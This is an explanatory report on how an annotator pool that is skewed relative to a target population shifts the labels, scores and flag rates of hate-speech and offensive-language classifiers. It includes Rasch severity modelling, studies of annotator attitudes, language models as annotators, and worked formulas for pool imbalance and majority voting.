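# How skewed annotator pools shift what hate-speech and offensive-language classifiers learn

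## Annotator pools, labels and classifiers

A hate-speech or offensive-language classifier is a program that estimates whether people would find a text hateful or offensive. Social media companies and forums use these classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse a collection of texts contains. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled. These annotators differ in what they find offensive, and they may not resemble the people affected by the classifier's decisions.

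### One post and ten readers

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) lists "Whatever you say, boss," a short reply on a discussion forum, among its examples of statements that people label differently. Suppose ten people read the reply, and six call it offensive and four do not.

Each of the ten is an annotator, a person (or a language model in a person's place) who labels texts. An annotator who answers "offensive" flags the post. The ten together are the annotator pool, and the flagged share of labels for this post is 60%. Suppose the forum's classifier is meant to reproduce the judgements of the forum's members, which makes the members the target population. Suppose also that the ten are a fair cross-section of those members.

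Five of the ten annotators are quick to hear contempt in such a remark, and four of them flag it. The other five are slower to take offence, and only two of them flag it. Annotator sensitivity here means how readily a person flags a text. If the forum had recruited all ten annotators from people like the slower five, it could expect about four flags instead of six, or 40% instead of 60%, even though the post and the members' opinions would be the same. This second pool is skewed, meaning that its mix of annotators differs from the target population in a way that affects the labels.

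### Definitions of hate speech and offensive language

Annotators normally work from written definitions. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do small paid tasks, to label 3,000 tweets. Their instructions defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. They defined offensive language as language that is "highly offensive to certain individuals or groups" but is not hate speech. Context also counted, so a tweet that repeated a slur to object to it was not hate speech, although it could still be offensive.

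Under these definitions, a phrase cannot be both offensive language and hate speech, but annotators could give a tweet both labels, and the instructions included an example with both.

Hate speech is usually the rarer label because its definition has more conditions. It requires a target group, and either hatred of that group or an intention to demean its members. "Whatever you say, boss" may offend its recipient, but few people would call it hate speech. In Kern and colleagues' data, between 51.6% and 59.0% of labels were "offensive" and between 26.8% and 33.5% were "hate speech". These figures do not show how common either kind of language was on Twitter, because the researchers picked tweets to cover different levels of disagreement.

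The ranges come from five layouts of the labelling task, which differed, for example, in whether both questions appeared on one screen or two. The researchers assigned annotators to layouts at random, so the gap of about seven points in the offensive labels is mainly an effect of the layout, not of who was labelling. "Annotation sensitivity" in the study's title refers to this effect, not to how sensitive the annotators are. A low flagged share is not enough to show that a pool is skewed, because the layout may have caused it.

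### From a label to a decision

The labelled texts form a training set. The developer usually starts with a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large amount of text, such as BERT, which Kern and colleagues used. During training, the model gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the score and the label (1 for "offensive", 0 for "not offensive"). When a post has six labels of 1 and four of 0, training pulls its score towards their average, 0.6. Labels from the skewed pool would pull it towards 0.4. In practice the score only roughly approaches these values, because the model also learns from every other text with similar wording.

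A classifier cannot correct the skew by itself. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, a simulation study of skewed pools, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators' characteristics are not available for new, unlabelled text, so a model cannot use them as an input. It receives only the words of the post and learns the pool's mix of opinions.

A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold above which the system acts. The forum software Discourse, for example, has offered a plugin that sends posts to Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The plugin's documentation describes 0.7 as a reasonable lower limit for flagging posts with the service's severe-toxicity model. Another setting makes the software ask writers to confirm that they want to post text that scores above a chosen value.

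The threshold determines whether a skew affects the user. With a threshold of 0.5, the forum flags "Whatever you say, boss" if it scores 0.6 but not if it scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the forum doesn't flag the post at either score, so the drop can't be seen from the decisions alone. The flagged share, the percentage of texts that the classifier marks at a given threshold, can therefore stay the same while the scores change.

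### Majority votes and individual labels

Before training, the developer has to decide what to do when annotators label the same text differently. A common choice is the majority vote, which gives each text the label that most annotators chose. It is simple and removes many careless errors, but it treats a post that six of ten people flagged the same as one that all ten flagged. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) object that majority voting can hide minority perspectives and that the real experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks.

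Majority voting also changes how a skew appears in the data. If a less sensitive pool reduces the flags on a post from six out of ten to four, the label flips from "offensive" to "not offensive", and a 20-point difference in flags becomes a 100-point difference in the label. A drop from nine flags to seven leaves the label unchanged and hides the skew. How the two effects balance across a dataset depends on how many texts split annotators almost evenly.

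The alternative is to keep every label. Kern and colleagues kept all three labels that each tweet received in each layout, so 2,250 training tweets became 6,750 training examples. Separate labels preserve the proportion of annotators who flagged a tweet and make it possible to check later which annotators flagged it. That check also requires information about the annotators, and Xu and Jurgens note that few datasets with individual labels include it. If the developer publishes only the majority label, outsiders cannot make the check.

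### How a pool becomes skewed

Developers seldom draw annotators at random from the people their classifier will serve. Eckman and colleagues observe that labels often come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and from convenience samples, made up of whoever is easiest to reach. Crowdworkers also select themselves, and *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that work from home attracts parents caring for children and people whose health or disability keeps them at home. Over 60% of crowdworkers in the United States are women, while in most other countries the majority are men. In the Global South, online crowds tend to over-represent educated young men of high social standing.

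The people who commission the work then filter the pool further, often by quality scores rather than background or experience, and some platforms let them exclude whole countries. Díaz and colleagues argue that this treats annotators as interchangeable. If a quality score penalises people who often disagree with other annotators, it may also skew the pool by removing unusually sensitive annotators along with careless ones.

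An unusual mix of annotators matters only if the trait behind it affects both who takes part and how they label, so Eckman and colleagues advise developers to look for traits that do both. A pool with too many night-shift workers is harmless if they flag the same texts as everyone else. Gender could matter for some tasks. Díaz and colleagues cite a finding that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. If that carries over to labelling, a mostly female American pool would be too sensitive to abuse. Demographic categories do not capture every relevant trait. Díaz and colleagues also describe a study in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better-aligned hate-speech models.

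A pool is therefore skewed only relative to a target population. The annotators on Prolific might suit a forum for American adults but be badly skewed for a forum in Nairobi. Even for one forum, the target population could be all its members, the adults of the country it operates in, or the groups that hateful posts attack. These populations may flag different proportions of the same texts, so a claim that a pool is skewed means little unless it names the population.

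### Two views of disagreement

Whether a skewed pool is also a biased one depends on what disagreement between annotators is taken to mean.

On the traditional view, each text has one correct label, and annotators who choose another have made an error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels. Bias is consistent error in one direction. Suppose the forum has a rule that sarcasm aimed at another member counts as offensive. Four of the original ten annotators are then wrong about "Whatever you say, boss", as are about six of the less sensitive ten, all by failing to flag it, so the less sensitive pool is more biased. But if the rule permits sarcasm, the correct label is "not offensive", and the less sensitive pool is more accurate than a representative cross-section of the members.

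On the other view, several judgements of the same text can be valid at once. An annotator who does not mind sarcasm has not made a mistake, and the classifier should reproduce the fact that 60% of the target population would flag the post. Bias is then a property of the pool rather than of any individual annotator, because the share of the pool that flags the post is 20 points lower than the share of the target population that would.

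Annotators can still make errors under the second view. Chew and colleagues measure error against the annotator's own standard, by asking whether people stand by their earlier label when they review it. In their example, two annotators label "Whatever you say, boss". Both regard sarcasm as offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of the disagreement in any dataset therefore comes from error or inconsistency rather than differences of opinion.

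The first view suits work under a detailed written policy, where moderators must be able to explain why a post broke a rule. It is harder to defend when the instructions ask for a personal reaction, because then there is no correct answer apart from people's reactions. The second view handles that case well, but someone has to decide whose reactions count. If the chosen population is indifferent to abuse of a minority, a classifier that faithfully reproduces its judgements will not flag that abuse. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to mix the two views, and propose a statistical model to estimate the balance. Eckman and colleagues take the second view and measure their classifiers against a target population.

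### How classifiers are used in 2026

Perspective API, an older kind of toxicity-scoring service, will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields. In a support thread, Discourse tells forum owners that its customers now sort posts with a language model, which they can adapt to each community's norms.

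Large platforms are moving the same way. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relays a Financial Times report that AI handled half of Meta's content review by June and that the company wanted to reach 90% by year's end. But according to a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), reductions of more than 90% may apply only to some types of content.

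Meta also uses human judgments to train and evaluate its AI moderation systems. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) describes Meta's current model as trained on the decisions of human moderators. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that in November employees complained that the systems miss nuance, and Meta replied that they make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, a figure that depends on who decided what counts as a mistake.

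Researchers also use language models as annotators. Kern and colleagues expected researchers to have a model label texts first and people review the labels, and warned that reviewers may rely too heavily on the model's suggestions. If a developer replaces a varied pool of annotators with one model, the labels reflect a much narrower range of sensitivities. Instructing the model to answer as a member of a particular group may not restore that variety, since Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which this worked less well on subjective tasks.

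*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate-speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. More than half used language models or the related transformer models, but only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

### The question

Suppose two pools label the same texts under the same instructions, and a developer trains the same kind of classifier on each set of labels. One pool matches a named target population and the other is less sensitive. The less sensitive pool may produce a smaller share of flagged labels, the classifier trained on its labels may give lower scores, and that classifier may then flag a smaller share of texts at the threshold in use. Each of these effects has to be measured separately, and its size matters as much as its direction.

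## Measuring how readily annotators flag offence

The simplest measure of an annotator's sensitivity is the flag rate, the percentage of texts that the annotator flags. This rate also depends on which texts the annotator is given. Suppose two of the forum's annotators, Ana and Ben, label 20 posts each. Ana flags 5 (25%) of hers, which came from a thread about gardening, and Ben flags 17 (85%) of his, which came from a political quarrel. Ben's higher rate doesn't show that he is more sensitive, because Ana might have flagged all 20 of his posts.

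One remedy is to give every annotator the same texts. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) had 857 American adults label the same 56 social media posts. This is impractical for a training set of tens of thousands of texts, where each annotator sees only a small part.

A developer can also assign texts to annotators at random, so that their batches are about equally offensive on average. The flag rates of large groups are then comparable, but an individual's flag rate is still imprecise. Someone with an even chance of flagging each of 20 posts could easily flag as few as 6 or as many as 14.

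### The many-facet Rasch model

*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) uses a model from educational testing to separate the annotator's influence from the text's. Georg Rasch's model predicts whether a person will answer a test question correctly, based on their ability and the question's difficulty. John Michael Linacre later extended it to examinations marked by judges, who may be generous or strict. Kennedy and colleagues treat social media comments as the examinees and annotators as the judges.

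Their annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was respectful, insulted a group or called for violence. Most questions had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model is:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

- p_k is the probability that the annotator chooses answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the answer one step less hateful. If k is "strongly agree" that a comment is insulting, k−1 is "agree".
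- θ_n (theta) is the hatefulness of comment n.
- δ_i (delta) is the difficulty of question i. Far fewer comments call for genocide than show disrespect, so the genocide question is more difficult.
- α_j (alpha) is the severity of annotator j.
- τ_k (tau) is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k from the answer below it.

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the more hateful answer is more likely.

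Suppose the forum has only one question, "Is this post offensive?", answered yes or no. The terms δ and τ are then the same for every post, so we can set both to zero. Ana's severity is −0.9 and Ben's is 0.9. If "Whatever you say, boss" has a θ of 0.5, Ana's log-odds of flagging it are 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, a probability of 80%. Ben's are 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, a probability of 40%.

| Post | θ | Ana flags it | Ben flags it |
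|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gardening post | −2.0 | 25% | 5% |
| "Whatever you say, boss" | 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Typical post from the quarrel | 2.5 | 97% | 83% |

With these values, the model predicts the flag rates at the start of this section almost exactly: 25% for Ana on the gardening thread and 83% for Ben on the quarrel. Yet Ana is the more sensitive of the two. Her log-odds of flagging any given post are 1.8 higher than Ben's, so her odds are about six times his. The difference between their flagging probabilities, in percentage points, is largest for the borderline post.

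### High severity means fewer flags

Because α has a minus sign before it, an annotator with a high severity is less likely to flag a text. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe the dataset built with this model in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, and explain high severity as a high threshold for hatefulness.

The word "severe" suits an examination, where a severe judge withholds marks. Here the marks measure hatefulness, so a severe annotator flags less, although in ordinary English a severe moderator would flag more. Other studies reverse the scale. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, for example, use a Rasch score that rises with a person's tendency to flag. Annotator sensitivity, as defined earlier, runs in the same direction and rises as α falls.

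### Linking annotators through shared texts

The model can compare two annotators only if shared posts connect them, either directly or through other annotators. Suppose no posts connect Ana and Ben. Adding 1 to Ben's severity and 1 to the θ of every post he labelled would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data could not show whether Ben flags readily or was given unusually offensive posts.

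Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments that each went to four annotators, and the other six came from a fixed reference set ranging from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The shared comments linked all the annotators into one network.

A forum could do the same by adding a few reference posts to every batch. To find out whether its annotator pool was skewed, it would also need a sample of its members to label those posts. The zero point of a severity scale is arbitrary, so if the forum compared its annotators only with each other, a pool in which everyone was insensitive would look normal.

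### Sensitivity and discernment

Severity is where a person draws the line between offensive and inoffensive texts, and discernment is how well the person tells them apart. Suppose Ana flags the ten worst posts in a batch of 20, while another annotator, Carl, tosses a coin for each post and also flags ten. A Rasch model bases severity only on the total when annotators label the same texts, so Ana and Carl would receive the same severity, even though Carl's labels contain no information about the posts. In a dataset of mostly harmless posts, Carl would look highly sensitive because he would flag half of them.

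Sachdeva and colleagues check for this with the infit statistic, which compares how random a person's answers are with how random the model predicts they will be. The expected value is 1. Higher values mean more randomness, and lower values may mean that the person favours certain answers whatever the comment. Sachdeva and colleagues excluded annotators with values below 0.37 or above 1.9. Kennedy and colleagues prefer this kind of check to measuring agreement between annotators, because two people with very different severities ought to disagree about some comments.

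Such checks can change the pool. Sachdeva and colleagues also removed people with extreme severities, along with those who worked too fast or failed to identify obvious targets of hatred. Together with checks on annotators' locations, these filters cut the pool from 11,143 annotators to 8,472. A developer who measures sensitivity only after removing the extremes will underestimate how much it varies. The infit filter may also remove people with consistent but unusual views. If a model places every comment on one scale, the ratings of someone who is offended by swearing but not by slurs could appear random.

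### Separating opinion from error

An annotator who does not mind sarcasm and one who fails to notice it could have the same severity. The statistical framework that Chew and colleagues propose separates them. It treats a person's label as the text's true label plus three sources of error:

- Instance difficulty comes from the text. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be praise or sarcasm, and without context nobody can be sure.
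- A stable annotator tendency stays with one person from text to text, such as a habit of missing sarcasm.
- Situational noise changes between sessions, for example because the annotator is tired or distracted.

In subjective tasks, an annotator's true label combines a shared reading of the text with the annotator's own stable interpretation. An annotator's severity in a Rasch model combines their stable tendency to flag offence with any part of that interpretation that is the same across texts. Separating the two requires annotators to review their own earlier labels, and measuring situational noise requires them to label the same texts more than once.

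The framework includes a test of whether a task has one shared truth or a separate truth for each person. Annotators give a reason for each label and later judge whether their own and other people's labels and reasons are valid. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in these judgements comes from the texts, the labellers, the judges and particular pairings of labeller and judge. If most of it comes from the texts, people probably share one standard and find some texts hard, whereas if most comes from the people and pairings, they probably have different standards.

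Chew and colleagues tried the test on 500 items from a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another. The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for texts, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labellers. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but these figures look mixed because the texts mattered almost as much as the judges. The estimate for judges also comes from only four people, who may differ mainly in how readily they accept other people's reasons. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs may agree because they share a shortcut or training. Personal standards probably matter more for offence than for logical inference, but we cannot confirm that from this trial.

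### Who flags less

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, recruited 641 people in the United States with varied racial and political backgrounds. Everyone rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and completed questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing, and five used African American English, a group of dialects that people and classifiers often mistake for abuse.

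For the anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted the ratings better than race or gender did. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). So did more conservative people (−0.37) and people who placed more value on the freedom to say offensive things (−0.39). People who thought hate speech more harmful rated the posts as more offensive (0.45). Because political leaning accounts for about 14% of the variation in ratings (the square of −0.37), many conservatives rated the posts as more offensive than many liberals did.

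Women gave higher ratings than men, and Black participants higher ratings than white participants, both by about 0.3 standard deviations. On the five-point scale, the average was 3.85 for Black participants and 3.59 for white ones. A gap of that size might change few yes-or-no labels, depending on people's threshold for answering yes.

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) studied many more people under less controlled conditions. They used the filtered version of Kennedy and colleagues' data, which has 135,556 labels of "hate", "not hate" or "unsure" on 39,565 posts. For each trait, they compared annotators with and without it on the same posts.

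Giorgi and colleagues asked whether people are more sensitive to hatred of their own group. Of 29 comparisons, 16 showed a statistically significant difference, with members of the group flagging more in 10 and less in 6. Only about a third of the comparisons therefore support the idea, even with a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1 after correcting for the number of comparisons, rather than the usual 0.05). Sachdeva and colleagues cite an earlier Rasch analysis of the same corpus that did find such a tendency in general, so the result may depend on the method.

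Most of the in-group differences were also small. Giorgi and colleagues measured prevalence, which is how often two groups disagree, and intensity, which is how one-sided the disagreements are. An intensity of 0 means the two groups give the more hateful label equally often, and 1 means the group with the trait always does. Most in-group intensities were between −0.25 and 0.25. If two groups disagreed on 30% of labels with an intensity of 0.25, the net difference would be 7.5% of labels. Differences were larger for transgender, Mormon and older annotators.

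Across hatred of all groups, the annotators who tended to flag less included teenagers and young adults, men, atheists and people with a PhD. Middle-aged and older people, religious people and those with only a high-school degree tended to flag more. The comparisons take one trait at a time, so the differences for young people and atheists may partly overlap.

Results for gender are less consistent elsewhere. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 people in the United Kingdom label texts for sexism and misogyny. Men flagged more than women, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Attitudes again mattered more. People who strongly favoured social hierarchies flagged less than people with moderate views, as did people who were strongly hostile to feminism. People who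 scored high on authoritarianism flagged more than moderates, but those who scored very high did not differ significantly from moderates. Because the study had so few annotators, and agreement between them was barely above chance, it is better evidence that attitudes have an effect than of how large the effect is.

### Different sensitivities to different texts

In the ratings that Sap and colleagues collected, more conservative participants found the anti-Black posts less offensive than others did but the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). A single severity value cannot represent this pattern, because it is based on the assumption that a person who is slow to flag one kind of text is slow to flag every kind.

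Ratings of posts in African American English show a similar reversal, but the evidence is weaker. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Conservative annotators rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than others did. In the first study, which had only five such posts, annotators' political leaning was not significantly associated with how offensive they rated those posts.

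A pool with too many conservatives could therefore be too lenient on anti-Black prejudice and too strict on African American English. The two skews would partly cancel out, so the share of posts the pool flagged might look normal. A classifier trained on its labels could then miss abuse of Black people while flagging their ordinary speech. Sap and colleagues looked for signs of this in Perspective API. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

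Giorgi and colleagues report that men flagged less than other annotators overall but flagged hatred of gay people more, with an intensity of 0.74.

People may also interpret the rating questions differently. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that older and younger annotators, and people with different personalities, responded to a set of questions about hate speech in different patterns. A gap between two groups' scores may therefore partly reflect how they understood the questions, not only how readily they take offence.

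Researchers can also measure sensitivity separately for each kind of text. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did so for posts about eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, giving each participant a Rasch score for each group. Each extra point of competence that participants attributed to a group, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group.

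Separate scores are less precise, however, because each of the eight was based on only seven posts. A forum would probably do better to choose the two or three kinds of text where mistakes would do the most harm, and include enough reference posts of each. It would also need separate scores before weighting labels by annotators' traits, since a weight that corrects the labels for one kind of text could distort them for another.

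### Language models as annotators

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed language models on the same severity scale as human annotators. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the ten questions about 70 reference comments from Kennedy and colleagues' data. Sachdeva and Boudol then estimated each model's severity, keeping the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from people's answers.

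All nine models had a lower severity than the median human annotator, meaning they flagged more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Given two neighbouring answers, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful one were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have higher severities (a correlation of 0.52), and so to flag less readily.

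The human annotators in this comparison were American crowdworkers. More than 80% were white, and nearly half had some graduate education. A population that took offence more easily could flag it as readily as the models do, or more readily.

The models' severity also varied with the question. All nine were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity would predict, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of people and 88% of models agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally, while applying the hate-speech label to almost any negative language near the name of a group.

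Every model also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the questions made most models flag less, although the change was significant only for the four least capable. The change was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

Giorgi and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce the differences between human annotators. They gave Solar, a small open model, the traits of each person in their dataset and had it label the same posts. They compared labels across 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target group. People's labels differed significantly in 900 of them, and the model's in only 65. Where both differed, the direction and strength of the model's differences were almost unrelated to those of the people's.

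## Calculating how the pool's make-up changes the labels

A developer who can estimate how readily each kind of annotator flags texts, and how much of the labelling each kind does, can predict how the pool's make-up will change the labels before anyone trains a classifier. The formulas and worked figures below are the author's own unless credited to someone else. They start from the rule that Eckman and colleagues use in their simulation.

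### The expected shift

The rule divides the target population into two halves, type A and type B. If a proportion p of the population would flag a text, a type A person flags it with probability p − β and a type B person with probability p + β, where β is the shift size. The two types are therefore 2β apart. For example, the slower half of the ten annotators flagged "Whatever you say, boss" 40% of the time and the quicker half 80%, so p is 0.6 and β is 0.2.

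Suppose a proportion a of the labels comes from type A. The expected flagged share is the weighted average of the two probabilities:

a(p − β) + (1 − a)(p + β) = p + β(1 − 2a)

In a balanced pool a is 1/2, the last term is zero, and the expected share is p. The other two pools fall below it:

| Pool | a | Expected flagged share | Change if β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1/2 | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
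| Two-to-one | 2/3 | p − β/3 | −3.3 points | −6.7 points | −10 points |
| Three-to-one | 3/4 | p − β/2 | −5 points | −10 points | −15 points |

A three-to-one pool would therefore flag "Whatever you say, boss" about 50% of the time instead of 60%. The shift is the same for every value of p, as long as both probabilities stay between 0 and 1, and it doesn't depend on the number of annotators. If a forum hires 400 people in a three-to-one ratio instead of 40, the flagged share varies less by chance, but its average is still about 10 percentage points too low.

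At β = 0.3, the two types of annotator are 60 percentage points apart on the same text, a much larger gap than most of the demographic differences in the previous section. The example given there for two of Giorgi and colleagues' groups, a net difference of 7.5% of labels, corresponds to a β of about 0.04. At that value, a three-to-one pool would lower the flagged share by only about two points, less than the seven-point effect of screen layout that Kern and colleagues found. A pool skewed on attitudes could shift the flagged share further, since attitudes usually predicted the ratings better than demographic traits did.

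The formula also works when the two types are not equally common in the target population. If type A makes up a proportion t of the population, the shift is −2β(a − t), where 2β is the gap between the types and a − t is the excess of type A in the pool. Suppose 60% of the forum's members are type A and β is 0.2. The flag rate is then 6 percentage points too low if the pool is 75% type A, and 4 points too high if it is 50% type A.

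### How the imbalance arises

An unusual mix of annotators changes the labels only if the same trait affects both who takes part and how they label. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, express this as a correlation between how likely a person is to do the work and how likely they are to give a particular label.

Suppose 3% of type A people and 1% of type B people sign up to label, and each does the same amount of work. The pool then has three type A people for every type B person. Survey statisticians calculate the resulting bias as the covariance between taking part and flagging, divided by the average participation rate. Type A's participation rate is one percentage point above the 2% average, and its flagging probability is β below average. Type B's participation rate is one point below average, and its flagging probability is β above. The covariance is therefore −0.01β, and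 dividing it by 0.02 gives −β/2, as in the table.

The correlation can also run the other way. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be more willing than most to label pictures of possible violations, and quicker to see a violation in them. A pool of such people would flag a larger share of the pictures. Volunteers who label hate speech because they have suffered from it might also flag more of what they see.

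### Texts that almost nobody or almost everybody flags

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so Eckman and colleagues set any calculated value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This changes the result for texts whose probabilities are near 0 or 1.

If nobody flagged a text in the original data, type A's probability would be −β, so the cut-off sets it to 0, while type B's rises to β. The expected share is then (1 − a)β, which is β/2 in the balanced pool, β/3 in the two-to-one pool and β/4 in the three-to-one pool. All three are above the original value of 0, and the increase is largest in the balanced pool. If everyone flagged the text, type B's probability stays at 1 and type A's falls to 1 − β. The expected shares are then 1 − β/2, 1 − 2β/3 and 1 − 3β/4, so the share falls even in the balanced pool.

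With β = 0.2, the expected shares are:

| Original share (p) | Balanced | Two-to-one | Three-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 43.3% | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 86.7% | 85% |

The skewed pools still flag less than the balanced pool in every row, but the gap at the two ends is half as large as in the middle. A skewed pool may flag more or less than the original annotators, depending on the text. In the three-to-one pool, the expected share is higher than the original annotators' share whenever p is less than β/3.

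This drift comes from the rule, and real annotators may not follow it. Someone who is quick to take offence will not necessarily flag one harmless gardening post in five. The Rasch model in the previous section needs no cut-off, because the gap between two annotators' probabilities of flagging a post narrows near 0 and 1.

### Why a rare class is affected most

When a class is common, the percentages for some texts rise and others fall, and these changes largely cancel out. A rare class has many texts near 0% and few near 100%, so the percentages mostly rise. The next table compares two invented datasets of 100 texts, again with β = 0.2. In the first, 10 texts start at 0%, 80 at 50% and 10 at 100%. In the second, 70 start at 0% and 30 at 50%.

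| Dataset | Original | Balanced | Two-to-one | Three-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% |
| Rare class | 15% | 22% | 17.7% | 15.5% |

For the rare class, the most skewed pool comes closest to the original share because its missing type B labels offset the upward drift. A developer who compared only these totals would conclude that it was the best of the three pools. Hate speech is a rare class in the simulation. Eckman and colleagues show that its original proportions cluster near 0, and they use this to explain why the share of hate labels in their balanced pool rises with β.

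A given drop is also proportionally larger for texts that are flagged less often. With β = 0.2, a three-to-one pool lowers a text's flag rate by 10 percentage points, which removes a fifth of the flags from a text at 50% and half from a text at 20%.

### When a skewed pool lowers the rate

A skewed pool does systematically lower the flagged share of labels, if three conditions hold.

For the total number of flags to fall, the over-represented annotators must flag less across most of the dataset. If they flag some kinds of text less and others more, as the conservative participants in Sap and colleagues' study did, the shifts can cancel out in the total.

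The pool's share of those annotators must also differ from the target population's by more than chance would explain. In a sample of 300 independent labels, the flagged share has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so a 3-point drop could easily be due to chance. With 36,000 labels, the standard error is below 0.3 points.

Finally, the change in the share of all texts flagged depends on how many texts people disagree about. If they disagree about only one text in ten, and a skewed pool flags those texts 10 points less often, the total falls by one point. A developer who labels a random sample of forum posts, most of them harmless, may therefore see almost no change in the total, even though the labels on the disputed posts have changed a good deal.

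### What majority voting does to the shift

The calculations so far cover individual labels, but many developers train on majority votes. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and counted 48 whose creators settled disagreements by simple majority.

Suppose a developer picks three annotators at random from a large pool for each text, and each flags it with probability q. The probability that a majority flags it, meaning exactly two or all three, is 3q²(1 − q) + q³. For a text with p = 0.5 and β = 0.2, q is 0.40 in a three-to-one pool and 0.5 in a balanced one. The majority label is then positive with probability 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352 in the three-to-one pool, against 0.5 in the balanced pool. The skewed pool therefore lowers the probability of a positive label by 10 percentage points with a single annotator and by nearly 15 with a majority vote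 of three.

For a text at p = 0.7, the labels fall from 0.7 to 0.6 and the majority from 0.784 to 0.648, a drop of nearly 14 points. The two texts behave very differently once there are more annotators. These are the chances that a majority flags each text:

| Annotators per text | p = 0.5, balanced | p = 0.5, three-to-one | p = 0.7, balanced | p = 0.7, three-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
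| 3 | 50% | 35.2% | 78.4% | 64.8% |
| 7 | 50% | 29.0% | 87.4% | 71.0% |
| 25 | 50% | 15.4% | 98.3% | 84.6% |
| 101 | 50% | 2.1% | 100% | 97.9% |

For the evenly split text, the gap keeps growing towards 50 points as annotators are added, because a large three-to-one group almost never produces a majority for "offensive". For the text at 0.7, the average label is more likely than not to be positive in both pools (0.7 and 0.6), so with enough annotators the majority in each pool flags it. The gap grows to about 16 points with seven annotators, then shrinks to 2 with 101. The gap is largest for a text that the skew moves from one side of 0.5 to the other, for example from 0.55 to 0.45, where it approaches 100 points.

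Few projects can afford enough annotators to shrink the gap. Wang and colleagues found no more than seven annotators in any project where everyone labelled every text, and most projects that divided the texts among a pool used two annotators per text.

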